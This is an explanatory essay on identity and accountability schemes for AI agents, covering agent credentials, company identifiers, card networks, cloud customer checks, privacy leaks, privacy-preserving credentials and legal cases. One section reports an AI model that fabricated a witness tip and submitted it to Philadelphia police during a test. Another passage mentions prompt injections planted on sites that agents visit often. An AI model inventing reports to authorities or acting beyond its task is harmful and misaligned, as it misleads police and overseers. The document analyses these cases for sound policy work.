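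KYA-OS is a technical specification that Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, donated to an industry group in March 2026. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), it represents a user's permission as a signed credential with a stated scope. The first of its three conformance levels accepts existing login identifiers, and full support for signed delegation and revocation starts at the second. A shop would therefore need to ask which level a "KYA" agent met before accepting it.

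Neither proposal settles who pays or who is liable. The website does the final check, but it relies on whoever identified the user, which might be a specialist company or just an email provider. Unless a law or contract makes that company responsible, the website bears the loss if the identification is wrong.

### Credentials for companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a unique code for a company or other organisation. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, wants agents to carry a signed version called the *verifiable LEI*, which it proposes as part of the infrastructure for agents' payments (GLEIF, 2026). In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) argues on GLEIF's behalf that the law already determines who is responsible for an agent, but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation is behind it.

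*AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes the chain of signatures. GLEIF accredits issuers, an issuer gives a credential to a company, and further credentials identify the company's officers and what they may authorize. The last link connects an officer to the agent. A shop could follow the signatures from the agent back to GLEIF.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) would distinguish the two companies called "Stripe, Inc" that both qualified for extended validation certificates, because each would have its own number. But a swindler who bought an anonymous shell company could still obtain an accurate LEI for it, because an LEI record can name a company's corporate parents but isn't a register of its ultimate owners.

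The company pays the issuer, as websites pay certificate authorities, so the issuer has some reason to be lenient. GLEIF can discipline an issuer by withdrawing its accreditation, but that doesn't compensate a shop that relied on a bad credential. Banks might also reuse the credentials. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a trial by GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements that is meant to spare small businesses from proving their identity again in each country. Reusing credentials would save money, but one issuer's mistake would then mislead every bank that relied on the credential.

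### Card networks

Card networks are in a stronger position because they already have contracts that decide who pays for fraud. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which supports purchases by agents, and similar work by Visa and Google. He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, limits set by its user, and a link to a real person who can withdraw permission. FIDO develops standards of this kind, so he is also promoting its work.

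The card issuer has usually identified Ana before she uses an agent. The issuer can check that she approved a payment, stop payments and reverse a charge. Banks and merchants pay for the system through fees and new equipment.

He mentions chip cards as a precedent, and their history shows how liability can encourage checking. American shops and banks were slow to adopt them. From October 2015, the card networks charged the cost of most counterfeit card fraud in shops to the shop or bank that had not moved to chips, so a shop without a chip reader could lose money on a fraudulent sale. A similar rule for agents could make a shop pay for the excess if it ignored a valid spending limit, and make the operator pay if its agent presented a false one.

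In October 2026 UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, called for clearer rules on digital verification before AI agents become common (Liang, 2026, *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*). The issue has become more pressing because agents raise new questions about authorization, delegation and liability.

### Customer checks for computing power

AI developers often rent computers from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies check customers much as banks do. They would identify customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Most customers would stay below the threshold and be unaffected.

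In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of all their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. A year later, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. In May 2025, the department issued guidance on export controls instead. Under this guidance, a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer based in China or certain other countries will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This gives the company a reason to ask customers questions, but it could also give the company a reason to avoid finding out, because the requirement depends on what it knows.

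Under all these schemes, the cloud company checks customers and bears the cost, at least at first. It is liable to the government if it breaks the rules, but not normally to people harmed by a customer's agent.

A threshold designed for training would also miss almost every agent. The American order that President Trump revoked set the threshold for reporting large models at 10²⁶ calculations. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per active parameter for each *token*, or piece of text. An agent that processed a million tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations, so it could do this 500 million times before reaching the threshold. Checks on every cloud customer would cover more agents, but not those running on people's own computers.

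### When a verified customer lends out its agent

A student could pass every identity check, open an account with an agent platform and sell the login to a stranger for $150. If the stranger then used the agent for fraud, the student's documents and the agent's signature would both still be genuine.

| Scheme | Who made the check | What the check still shows | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
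| Bank KYC | The bank | The student's real name | The bank can freeze the account, if money remains |
| Know your agent | The platform or an identity company | That the student's account gave permission | The issuer can revoke the credential, and a website can refuse the agent |
| Verifiable LEI | An accredited issuer | The platform's company, if it has one; nothing about the student | The company can cancel the agent's authority |
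| Card network | The card issuer | Whose card paid | The issuer can block or reverse the payment |
| KYC for compute | The cloud company | The platform that rented the computers | The cloud company can cut off the platform, with all its other users |

In every row, the victim's complaint leads to someone other than the stranger. The platform can monitor for signs that an account has changed hands, such as a new location or an abrupt change in the agent's tasks. This is harder for a platform than for a bank, because a good agent is meant to do many kinds of work at odd hours. Some people also share their accounts innocently, as when Ana lets her son use her agent to order school books.

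Identification still makes repeated abuse more expensive. An operator that gains $200 before each ban would keep $190 after buying a new $10 domain, but only $50 after paying a student $150 to use his name. The student can't sell his name many times either, if platforms remember it after a ban. Identity checks therefore limit an attacker who could otherwise register any number of new names to those of real people willing to lend theirs.

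## What identification costs in privacy

Identification can harm privacy in three ways. First, checks like a bank's make it harder for a banned operator to return, but they also leave copies of passports with every company that performs them, and thieves can steal those copies. Second, services that see the same identifier can combine what each knows about a person. Third, people who are named, or fear they will be, may avoid doing lawful things. These problems need different remedies, since deleting passport scans sooner, for example, does not stop two websites from comparing their logs.

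### Identity documents that leak

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has to identify its customers much as a bank does. A breach that began in December 2024 exposed the records of 69,461 people, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. The records included bank account numbers, balances, transaction histories, and photos of passports and other government IDs. Criminals bribed overseas support agents who had access to the data, then demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and made the theft public.

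Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on its response to the data theft, or about $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, call the breach the biggest security incident in the company's history. The stolen data contained no passwords, but a caller who knows a customer's balance and recent transactions can pass as a Coinbase employee and persuade her to move her money. Coinbase had kept these records partly to protect customers from impersonation. Some customers also had reason to fear for their safety, because kidnappers had been targeting people in the cryptocurrency business.

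The chat platform Discord had a similar breach in 2025. Discord said in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. A support contractor, 5CA, had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. They had reason to exaggerate because they wanted a ransom, and Discord had reason to keep the number low.

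Both thefts went through customer support, where staff may need to see private records to resolve a problem. Encrypting the files would not have stopped a bribed employee who was allowed to open them, but keeping fewer files would have helped. A company that receives 1,000 ID photos a day would hold 365,000 if it kept each for a year, but only 7,000 if it deleted them after a week. Discord later ran a brief test with another vendor, Persona, in which submitted information could be stored for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). However, a company that may have to tell a court years later who a customer was cannot delete everything after a week. The same problem arose under South Korea's real-name law for websites when thieves stole users' data.

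Logs of agent IDs would be another kind of record worth stealing. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked logs to pick out valuable targets. Attackers could also learn from the logs which sites an agent visits often, then plant a prompt injection on one of them.

### The public register of domain owners

For years, anyone could use WHOIS, the directory of domain registrations, to look up the name, postal address, phone number and email address of the person who had registered a .com domain. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, required registrars, the companies that sell them, to make these details public.

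Spammers and harassers could use the WHOIS directory as easily as the police could. In *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse* (2014), Leontiadis and Christin registered 400 domains under invented identities, with contact details they controlled. Over six months they recorded misuse of those details, which shows that people were harvesting the directory. Registrants who wanted privacy could pay a proxy service to appear in their place. Criminals could also use a proxy or enter false details, so the directory exposed honest people most reliably.

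In May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and ICANN allowed registrars to hide most of domain owners' personal details. Investigators could no longer take the email address behind one phishing site and search for every other domain registered with it. In a survey that year by two anti-abuse industry groups, APWG and M3AAWG, investigators said the change was impeding their work. The respondents wanted the data back, so the survey is better evidence that they missed it than of how much more crime succeeded.

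Later studies show how much registration data remained available. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found registration dates for 62.4% of the phishing domains it looked up in WHOIS and its successor, RDAP. Adding other sources, such as certificate logs, raised the share to about 76%. Some of the gaps may have had causes other than European law. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) obtained WHOIS records for about 96% of more than 240 million domains, but records for some country domains, such as Germany's .de, contained very little. It calls large-scale access to this data essential for security work and recommends that country registries provide complete records in a uniform way, within data protection law.

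That recommendation is meant to connect an abused domain with its registrar and find someone to contact, which rarely requires a registrant's home address. The search by email address is harder to replace because it linked everything one person had registered, but those links also made the directory dangerous to honest registrants. For agents, the sensible equivalent is to publish the operator's name and a contact for complaints, and to keep the user's name out of the public record.

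### What an agent's requests reveal

Websites and data brokers already track which pages people visit. An agent's requests can reveal more, because the agent may pass on some of the user's instructions. Flanagan contrasts an observer who knows that somebody visited several airline websites with one who knows that she asked an agent for a flight that suits a particular medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A detailed delegation record could contain all of that, even though nobody involved in the booking needs all of it.

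A lasting identifier lets outsiders assemble such a picture even when each record is brief. Suppose Ana's agent signs all its requests with one key that belongs to her, with the fingerprint 7f3a:

| Site | Entry in its log for key 7f3a | What the site knows from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Asked for a first pregnancy appointment, mornings only | A patient's medical question, perhaps with no name yet |
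| Employer | Downloaded the parental leave policy | Ana's name and salary |
| Landlord | Asked about a two-bedroom flat from March, at most $1,400 a month | An applicant's budget |

None of the three knows much alone. But if somebody buys or steals the logs and sorts them by key, the employer's entry shows that all of them are about Ana. Her landlord could then learn that she is pregnant and may soon be on leave, and her employer could learn that she is looking for a bigger home.

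In the Web Bot Auth draft, Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a specific person, because this exposes personal information and allows tracking. They recommend that a key represent a role, a company or a piece of software instead. They also advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless these are strictly necessary. ShopHelper's users are fairly safe under this advice, because thousands of them share the company's key. Ana would be less safe if she ran an agent from her own domain, because sites could recognise her by the domain even if she replaced her key every day. Meunier and Major state that the protocol is the wrong one for an agent that does not want to identify itself.

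Leaving out signatures would not make an agent private. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by someone who can watch a user's connection, such as an internet provider. The content is encrypted, but the attacker can see which domains the agent contacts, and when. A research agent visits 70 to 140 domains to answer one question, which makes a distinctive pattern. By the paper's measure, the attack recovered more than 73% of the function and subject matter of users' prompts. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

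The traits belonged to invented users, and the attack assumes that the user does not use a VPN or encrypt domain lookups. The best defences tested reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. Running the agent on a company's servers would hide the pattern from Ana's internet provider, but the company would see everything the agent did.

### Lawful acts that people avoid

Lawyers call it a *chilling effect* when fear of consequences stops people from doing something they are allowed to do. It is the hardest of the three costs to measure because nobody records the questions people decided not to ask.

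Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) is one of the better attempts to measure whether surveillance deters lawful reading. In June 2013, newspapers revealed how widely the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, which are lawful to read. Views dropped suddenly after the news, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Interest in terrorism can change for other reasons, and the readers feared surveillance by a government rather than identification by a website. Still, the belief that somebody might be watching seems to have deterred people who had not been named or punished.

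Chan and colleagues expect something similar if people must attach their identities to agents. They say this could threaten personal safety and lead to fewer whistleblowers and fewer novel ideas, and they conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. A person who uses an agent to read about bankruptcy, or to find a lawyer before leaving a violent husband, has reason to care who can link the request to her.

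A voluntary scheme can have the same effect as a mandatory one if sites begin to distrust anyone who stays outside it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warns that, under its own proposal, people who decline to prove that they are human might have their writing dismissed as disinformation. A hostile government could also silence credible critics by denying them credentials.

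### Proving less than a name

Researchers have developed several ways for a user or her agent to prove something useful without showing a name to every site.

| Technique | Accountability it keeps | What it gives up | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identifier for each site | A site can recognise and block a returning user | Sites cannot warn one another, and a blocked user can start again | The software that holds the keys |
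| Privacy Pass token | A site knows that somebody checked the visitor | Nobody can trace or block one particular visitor | The company that made the check, and the issuer of the token |
| Personhood credential | Bans last, because each person can get only a few credentials | A victim has no name to sue | The issuer, to give each person only one |
| Escrowed identity | A victim with a valid claim can get a name | Privacy from the holder, and from anyone who can compel it | The holder, and whoever approves requests |

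**Separate identifiers.** Ana's software can keep one master secret and calculate a different key for each site from the secret and the site's name. The clinic might see key 91c2 and the landlord key d405, and neither could calculate the other's key or tell that both came from Ana. A platform such as ShopHelper should do the same with the user IDs it sends to sites, because sites could use a single hashed ID to link her activity as easily as they could use her name.

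The separation fails if she gives both sites the same email address, and the ordinary text she writes can identify her too. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 people had written on the forum Hacker News, without their names or usernames. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them, for $1 to $4 per person. 90% of the names it offered were right. These people had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

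A second method, which matched accounts within a fixed set of candidates, linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, with 99% of its matches correct. An older method without language models linked 0.1%. On the harder task of linking the same person's accounts in different film forums, the new method linked only 2.8%. Separate keys are therefore still worth having, but an agent should also avoid volunteering facts about its user that a site doesn't need.

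**Privacy Pass.** Sometimes a site does not need to recognise a visitor at all and only wants to know that she has passed some check, such as having a paid account with a reputable platform. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, provides tokens for this. One version uses a *blind signature*, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. The small RSA key from the laptop example shows how this works, with n = 33, the public number 3 and the issuer's private number 7:

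1. Ana's software creates a token with the fingerprint 4 and picks a secret number, 8. It calculates 4 × 8³ = 2,048, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 2.
2. The issuer confirms that Ana has passed the check. It calculates 2⁷ = 128 and returns the remainder, 29.
3. Her software removes the effect of the 8. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 29, because 8 × 29 = 232 leaves a remainder of 1. It gets 29 × 29 = 841, which leaves 16.
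4. The site receives the token and the signature, 16. It calculates 16³ = 4,096, gets a remainder of 4, and accepts the token if nobody has used it before.

The issuer saw only 2 and 29, and the site sees only 4 and 16. With keys of realistic size, the two cannot match their records even if they cooperate. The issuer can limit how many tokens Ana gets each day, which slows down a scraper. But if she misuses one, the site cannot tell the issuer whose it was, so the issuer does not know whom to cut off.

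The protection depends on many people using the same issuer and the same key. A dishonest issuer could sign Ana's tokens with a key it used for nobody else, and every site would then recognise her. To detect this, her software should check that other users see the same public key. A token also proves only what the issuer checked.

**Personhood credentials.** A site that wants bans to last needs to recognise a person who comes back, even if it never learns her name. Adler and colleagues propose a credential that shows its holder is a real person, with two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can link her activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together. They do not prescribe a design, but one could work like this:

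1. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that Ana is a real person who has not had a credential from it before. It signs a secret on her phone without seeing it.
2. When she visits a shop, her phone calculates a pseudonym from that secret and the shop's name.
3. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that a trusted issuer signed the secret and that the pseudonym came from it.
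4. If the shop bans the pseudonym, Ana cannot make another one there from the same credential. Other shops see different pseudonyms.

This credential is close to the free, irreplaceable name that Friedman and Resnick considered, but Adler and colleagues deliberately weaken it by having several issuers, so that no single institution can exclude someone from the internet. If a shop accepts five issuers, a banned user could return four times. That is a tolerable drawback of avoiding a monopoly, since without credentials she could return thousands of times. People could still lend or sell their credentials, so issuers would have to periodically verify holders again.

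Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its principal's credential to show that a real person stands behind it. A site could see that twenty agents bidding in an auction belong to one person. But they acknowledge that a credential alone does not identify anyone a victim could sue. They also note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on government IDs would exclude many of them at first. Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID, a related system. The paper discloses this connection and says it endorses no particular system.

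**Escrowed identity.** Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, which would keep Ana's name private unless a dispute made it necessary to disclose it. The intermediary could check her passport and give her agent a different signed reference number for each site. The shop would store its number with the order. If the shop later had a valid claim, it would send the number to the intermediary, which would look up the name.

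The intermediary could still link everything Ana does, and it would hold the kind of file that thieves took from Coinbase. Dividing the information between two organisations reduces both risks. Suppose the number 1234 stands for Ana's entry in the file of names. One organisation stores a random number, 8071, and the other stores 3163. Their sum is 11,234, whose last four digits are 1234, but nobody can learn anything about her from either number alone. A bribed employee at one organisation could not read the record. A government with power over both still could, so the organisations should be in different countries or have strong legal protection.

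Domain registration has worked roughly like this since 2018, with registrars holding the names and deciding whom to tell. The investigators' complaints suggest that the rules for opening a record matter as much as the cryptography. If requests take months, the record is of little use to the shop, and if the intermediary approves every request, Ana has little privacy. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a record, and under what conditions. A reasonable minimum would be a court order or a comparable independent decision, notice to the user unless a judge forbids it, and a public count of the records the intermediary opens.

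The operator is the natural intermediary for most purchases because it already knows who its customer is. ShopHelper could sign the order with the company's key, add a user ID that works only at that shop, and disclose Ana's name if a dispute required it. The shop could then block her account or pursue a claim, and the clinic and the landlord could not use the ID to recognise her. People who run their own agents would have more use for a separate intermediary, but only those willing to be found would sign up.

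## Whether identification leads to accountability

People usually accept the drawbacks of identification because they expect identifiable parties to have to answer for the harm they do. Whether this happens also depends on several other factors.

### From a harm to a penalty

Six things have to happen in order before anyone is held accountable for a harm. The table gives an invented probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. One column is for a company in the victim's country and the other is for a swindler abroad.

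| What has to happen | Company nearby | Swindler abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The victim ties it to an identifier | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The identifier leads to the right person or company | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A court or regulator can reach that party | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A rule makes that party liable | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Somebody collects the penalty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **All six** | **4.9%** | **0.06%** |
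| **All six, with perfect identification** | **24.3%** | **0.3%** |

The chance of a penalty is the product of the six probabilities. Perfect identification raises the second and third to 1, which multiplies that chance by five in both columns (1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5)). Suppose each abuse earns $200 and the penalty is $2,000. The company's expected penalty rises from $97 to $486, so abuse stops being profitable. The swindler's rises only from $1.20 to $6, which gives him no reason to stop. If identification did not improve but his chances of being reached and of having to pay each rose to 0.9, his expected penalty would be multiplied by 81.

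The probabilities affect one another. A swindler who expects his victims to learn his name may move to a country that won't extradite him, so better identification can make parties harder to reach. Identification can also point to the wrong person, as British police found when they traced internet addresses.

Banning an agent takes fewer steps than suing the person responsible for it. The website has to notice the abuse and recognise the agent's identifier, but it does not have to find that person, go to court or collect any money.

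### Real names in South Korea

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users normally proved who they were with the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. They could still post under a nickname, but the police could find out who they were. The law at first covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000.

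The law was meant to reduce abuse but had little effect. By an official count, the share of abusive comments fell from 13.9% to 13.0%. Daegon Cho's 2011 study was somewhat more favourable. It found less abusive language after the law took effect and a temporary drop in participation.

The law made it easier to connect a comment with a person, but it didn't give police or prosecutors more time to pursue insults. It was also hard to enforce against foreign sites. In 2009, rather than verify users, Google turned off YouTube uploads and comments for anyone whose country setting was South Korea. Koreans could avoid the restriction by choosing another country.

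In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's internet real-name law in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and held that the law restricted free expression too much.

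Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey (2016) found that commenters who showed their names on the German petition website openPetition were often more aggressive than those who chose to hide them. They counted aggressive expressions in 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions. They suggest that many commenters believed they were defending a social norm, and that a real name made their criticism more credible. The study casts doubt on the assumption that people behave badly mainly because they are anonymous.

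The commenters chose whether to show their names, so the study does not show that naming people makes them aggressive. Angry comments under a petition, often aimed at politicians or companies, also differ from harassment of a private person. But a name deters only people who expect it to cause them trouble. The operator of an agent that floods a small website with requests may sign each one because he thinks he is doing nothing wrong.

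### Known people who never pay

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Investigators had identified them by name and unit, and the FBI published wanted posters with their photographs. None of the five has stood trial in the United States, and neither have the six Russian officers whom prosecutors charged in 2020 over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks.

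Whether an identified suspect is punished depends heavily on where he lives, as a 2017 case shows. Prosecutors charged four men over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. Investigators had identified all four equally well, but three of them, including two officers of Russia's security service, were in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. The fourth, Karim Baratov, was a hacker for hire who lived in Canada. Canadian police arrested him, he pleaded guilty, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

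Indictments also limit where the accused can travel, support sanctions and give other governments a public account of the evidence. These effects harm the accused, but much less than a prison sentence would.

Fines can be hard to collect even when the regulator knows whom it has fined. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about 0.003%. The Federal Trade Commission, which also pursues illegal callers, had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won, or about 8%. Many of the callers were individuals or small companies with few assets. The FCC also has to ask the Department of Justice to sue when a fine goes unpaid. These figures are old, and collection can take years.

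Sometimes a jury acquits a person whom the authorities have identified and can reach. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted that he commissioned the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, which had signed the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Lingo needed the FCC's permission to stay in business, which gave it a strong reason to settle.

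### Removal from a system the offender needs

Identification has worked best where the offender depended on a system that could exclude it. DigiNotar could not sell certificates that browsers rejected, so browser makers could hold it accountable without finding its owners or collecting a fine. American phone companies similarly depend on the FCC's robocall database, since other providers may not accept calls directly from a company that the FCC has removed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers for deficient filings, so the number is weak evidence of how many carried illegal calls.

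Accountability is possible even when nobody knows the offender's name. In a 2011 study, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and recorded which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in the study. Follow-up research found that when the owners of counterfeited brands complained to the card networks, banks closed the sellers' accounts. New accounts were hard to get, whereas sellers could replace a domain name in minutes.

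Disconnecting a host that supports abuse may not have a lasting effect if replacements are available. In November 2008 two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled large numbers of infected computers. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then returned to its old level within months as spammers found other hosts.

Most AI agents depend on a model provider, a hosting company and, if they buy things, a payment service. These companies can cut off an abusive operator more quickly than a court can fine it. An operator that runs an open-weight model at home and buys nothing depends on far fewer of them.

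### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

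Nobody at the police department knew about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to investigators. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

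The process failed at the first step, noticing the harm. Once Anthropic noticed, it knew whose agent it was, and a large American company is easy for a court to reach. It is less clear what a court could have done, because laws against false reports generally require that a person knew the report was false, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about this one when the model sent it.

| Scheme | What it would probably have changed |
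|---|---|
| Signed requests | The police could have seen that the tip came from Anthropic, but only if their website checked signatures and somebody looked |
| An ID for each agent session | Anthropic could have found the right test run more easily, after somebody noticed the tip |
| Vouched-for company names and customer checks | Nothing, because the operator was a genuine and well-known company |
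| Enforced limits on the agent's authority | A control that let the agent read pages but blocked it from submitting forms would have stopped the tip |
| Revocation | It could have prevented more tips, but not the first |
| Proof that a human is submitting the form | It would have blocked the tip, but might also have deterred frightened witnesses |

A signature would have been more valuable if the operator had not come forward. The police would then have had at most an internet address, which might have led only to a data centre. A signature would also have let the website queue tips from agents separately or refuse them, which is probably a police site's best use of one.

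Limits on what the agent could do would have helped most, and Anthropic could have imposed them without help from the police. Anthropic's written instructions left a gap, and instructions work only if the model follows them. Software between the model and the web could have blocked all form submissions.

Anthropic did give an explanation, which is part of accountability. It published a report on this and other incidents, and Fortune reports that the company also notified each government agency involved and said it was changing its training. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. But it decided for itself when to look and what to publish. A legal duty to monitor agents and report incidents promptly would shorten the next delay more than another identifier would.

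### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, is almost the reverse of the Philadelphia case. Amazon had noticed what Comet was doing and knew who operated it. The dispute was about what the law required of Perplexity.

The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* describes what happens when a customer asks the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find something on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, both of which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

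On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the appeals court held that a company could not keep using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even with the account owners' permission.

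The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, then cancelled the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges held that when a customer gives the assistant a task, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

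This is not a final judgment, since the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) also notes that the judges were deciding a new question on the facts in front of them. Comet works inside the customer's own browser. A court might treat an agent like ShopHelper differently because it runs on its operator's servers and needs less direction.

If Comet had identified itself with every request, Amazon could have distinguished the assistant's visits from its customers' own and blocked the assistant more easily. But an identifier would not have made the visits unlawful. The ruling concerns only two laws about access to computers, so it does not settle whether a contract or a future statute could require agents to identify themselves, or who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

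### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that tying agents to people will not be enough. They imagine a man who asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent connected his house to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection.

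The term *thin identity* means that the law can tie an agent's act to a human. Most proposals for identifying agents aim at this, as do banks' customer checks. *Thick identity* means telling the agents themselves apart by grouping AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

Arbel and colleagues begin their argument for thick identity with the limits of holding humans responsible. The human may be abroad or have no money. Even a human who is nearby and can pay may not have been able to prevent the harm, because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision. Their analogy is a shop employee who commits a murder. The law can hold a careless employer liable, but it also punishes the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime.

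They think the law could influence agents in the same way. Their claim is about behaviour, so it does not require an agent to be conscious or feel fear. An agent pursuing a goal will tend to avoid actions that make the goal harder to achieve, so a penalty that takes away resources it needs should change what it does. But the penalty has to fall on the agent responsible. If one of two identical twins always gets the blame for what the other does, punishment will not deter the guilty one unless she cares about her sister.

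To make this practical, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, which humans would own and AI agents would run:

1. A human registers the A-corp in a public registry, discloses who owns it and gives it some money.
2. An AI manager receives the A-corp's private key, and the registry publishes the matching public key.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, such as one to spend up to $100.
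4. Anyone dealing with an agent checks its credential and permissions against the registry.
5. Any act within those permissions counts legally as the A-corp's own. If it causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp and a court can seize its assets.

The A-corp would achieve thin identity through its registered owners. It is meant to achieve thick identity without anyone working out which agents share which goals. Because agents need money and computing power to act, a manager would have good reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. An A-corp that made bad choices would lose its assets and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals.

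Proponents of A-corps doubt that enough people would adopt them voluntarily, because pedestrians can't choose which AI-driven car hits them, some agents would lie about their identity, and some businesses would prefer not to know it. They therefore want laws that require agents to register before taking significant actions and require businesses to check. In ordinary transactions, the business would learn the A-corp's name but not its owner's.

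The proposal's main advantage is that it deals with the last steps in the chain. A court could seize the A-corp's money without finding its owner, as long as the money was somewhere the court could reach. The proposal would also simplify Ana's dispute. If her agent had bought the laptop with a valid A-corp credential, the shop would not need to know whether a web page had hijacked the agent, because the A-corp would have to pay either way.

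The A-corp might not be able to pay in full. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which means that owners normally lose only what they have put into the A-corp. If Ana's A-corp held $1,000, the shop could recover at most $1,000 of its $2,400 unless a court made the owner pay the rest. Courts can do that when an owner has given a company far too little money, but a lawsuit over $1,400 would rarely be worth its cost. A minimum capital requirement would help, but the article does not set one. The registry could also list stand-ins as owners, as company registers do now.

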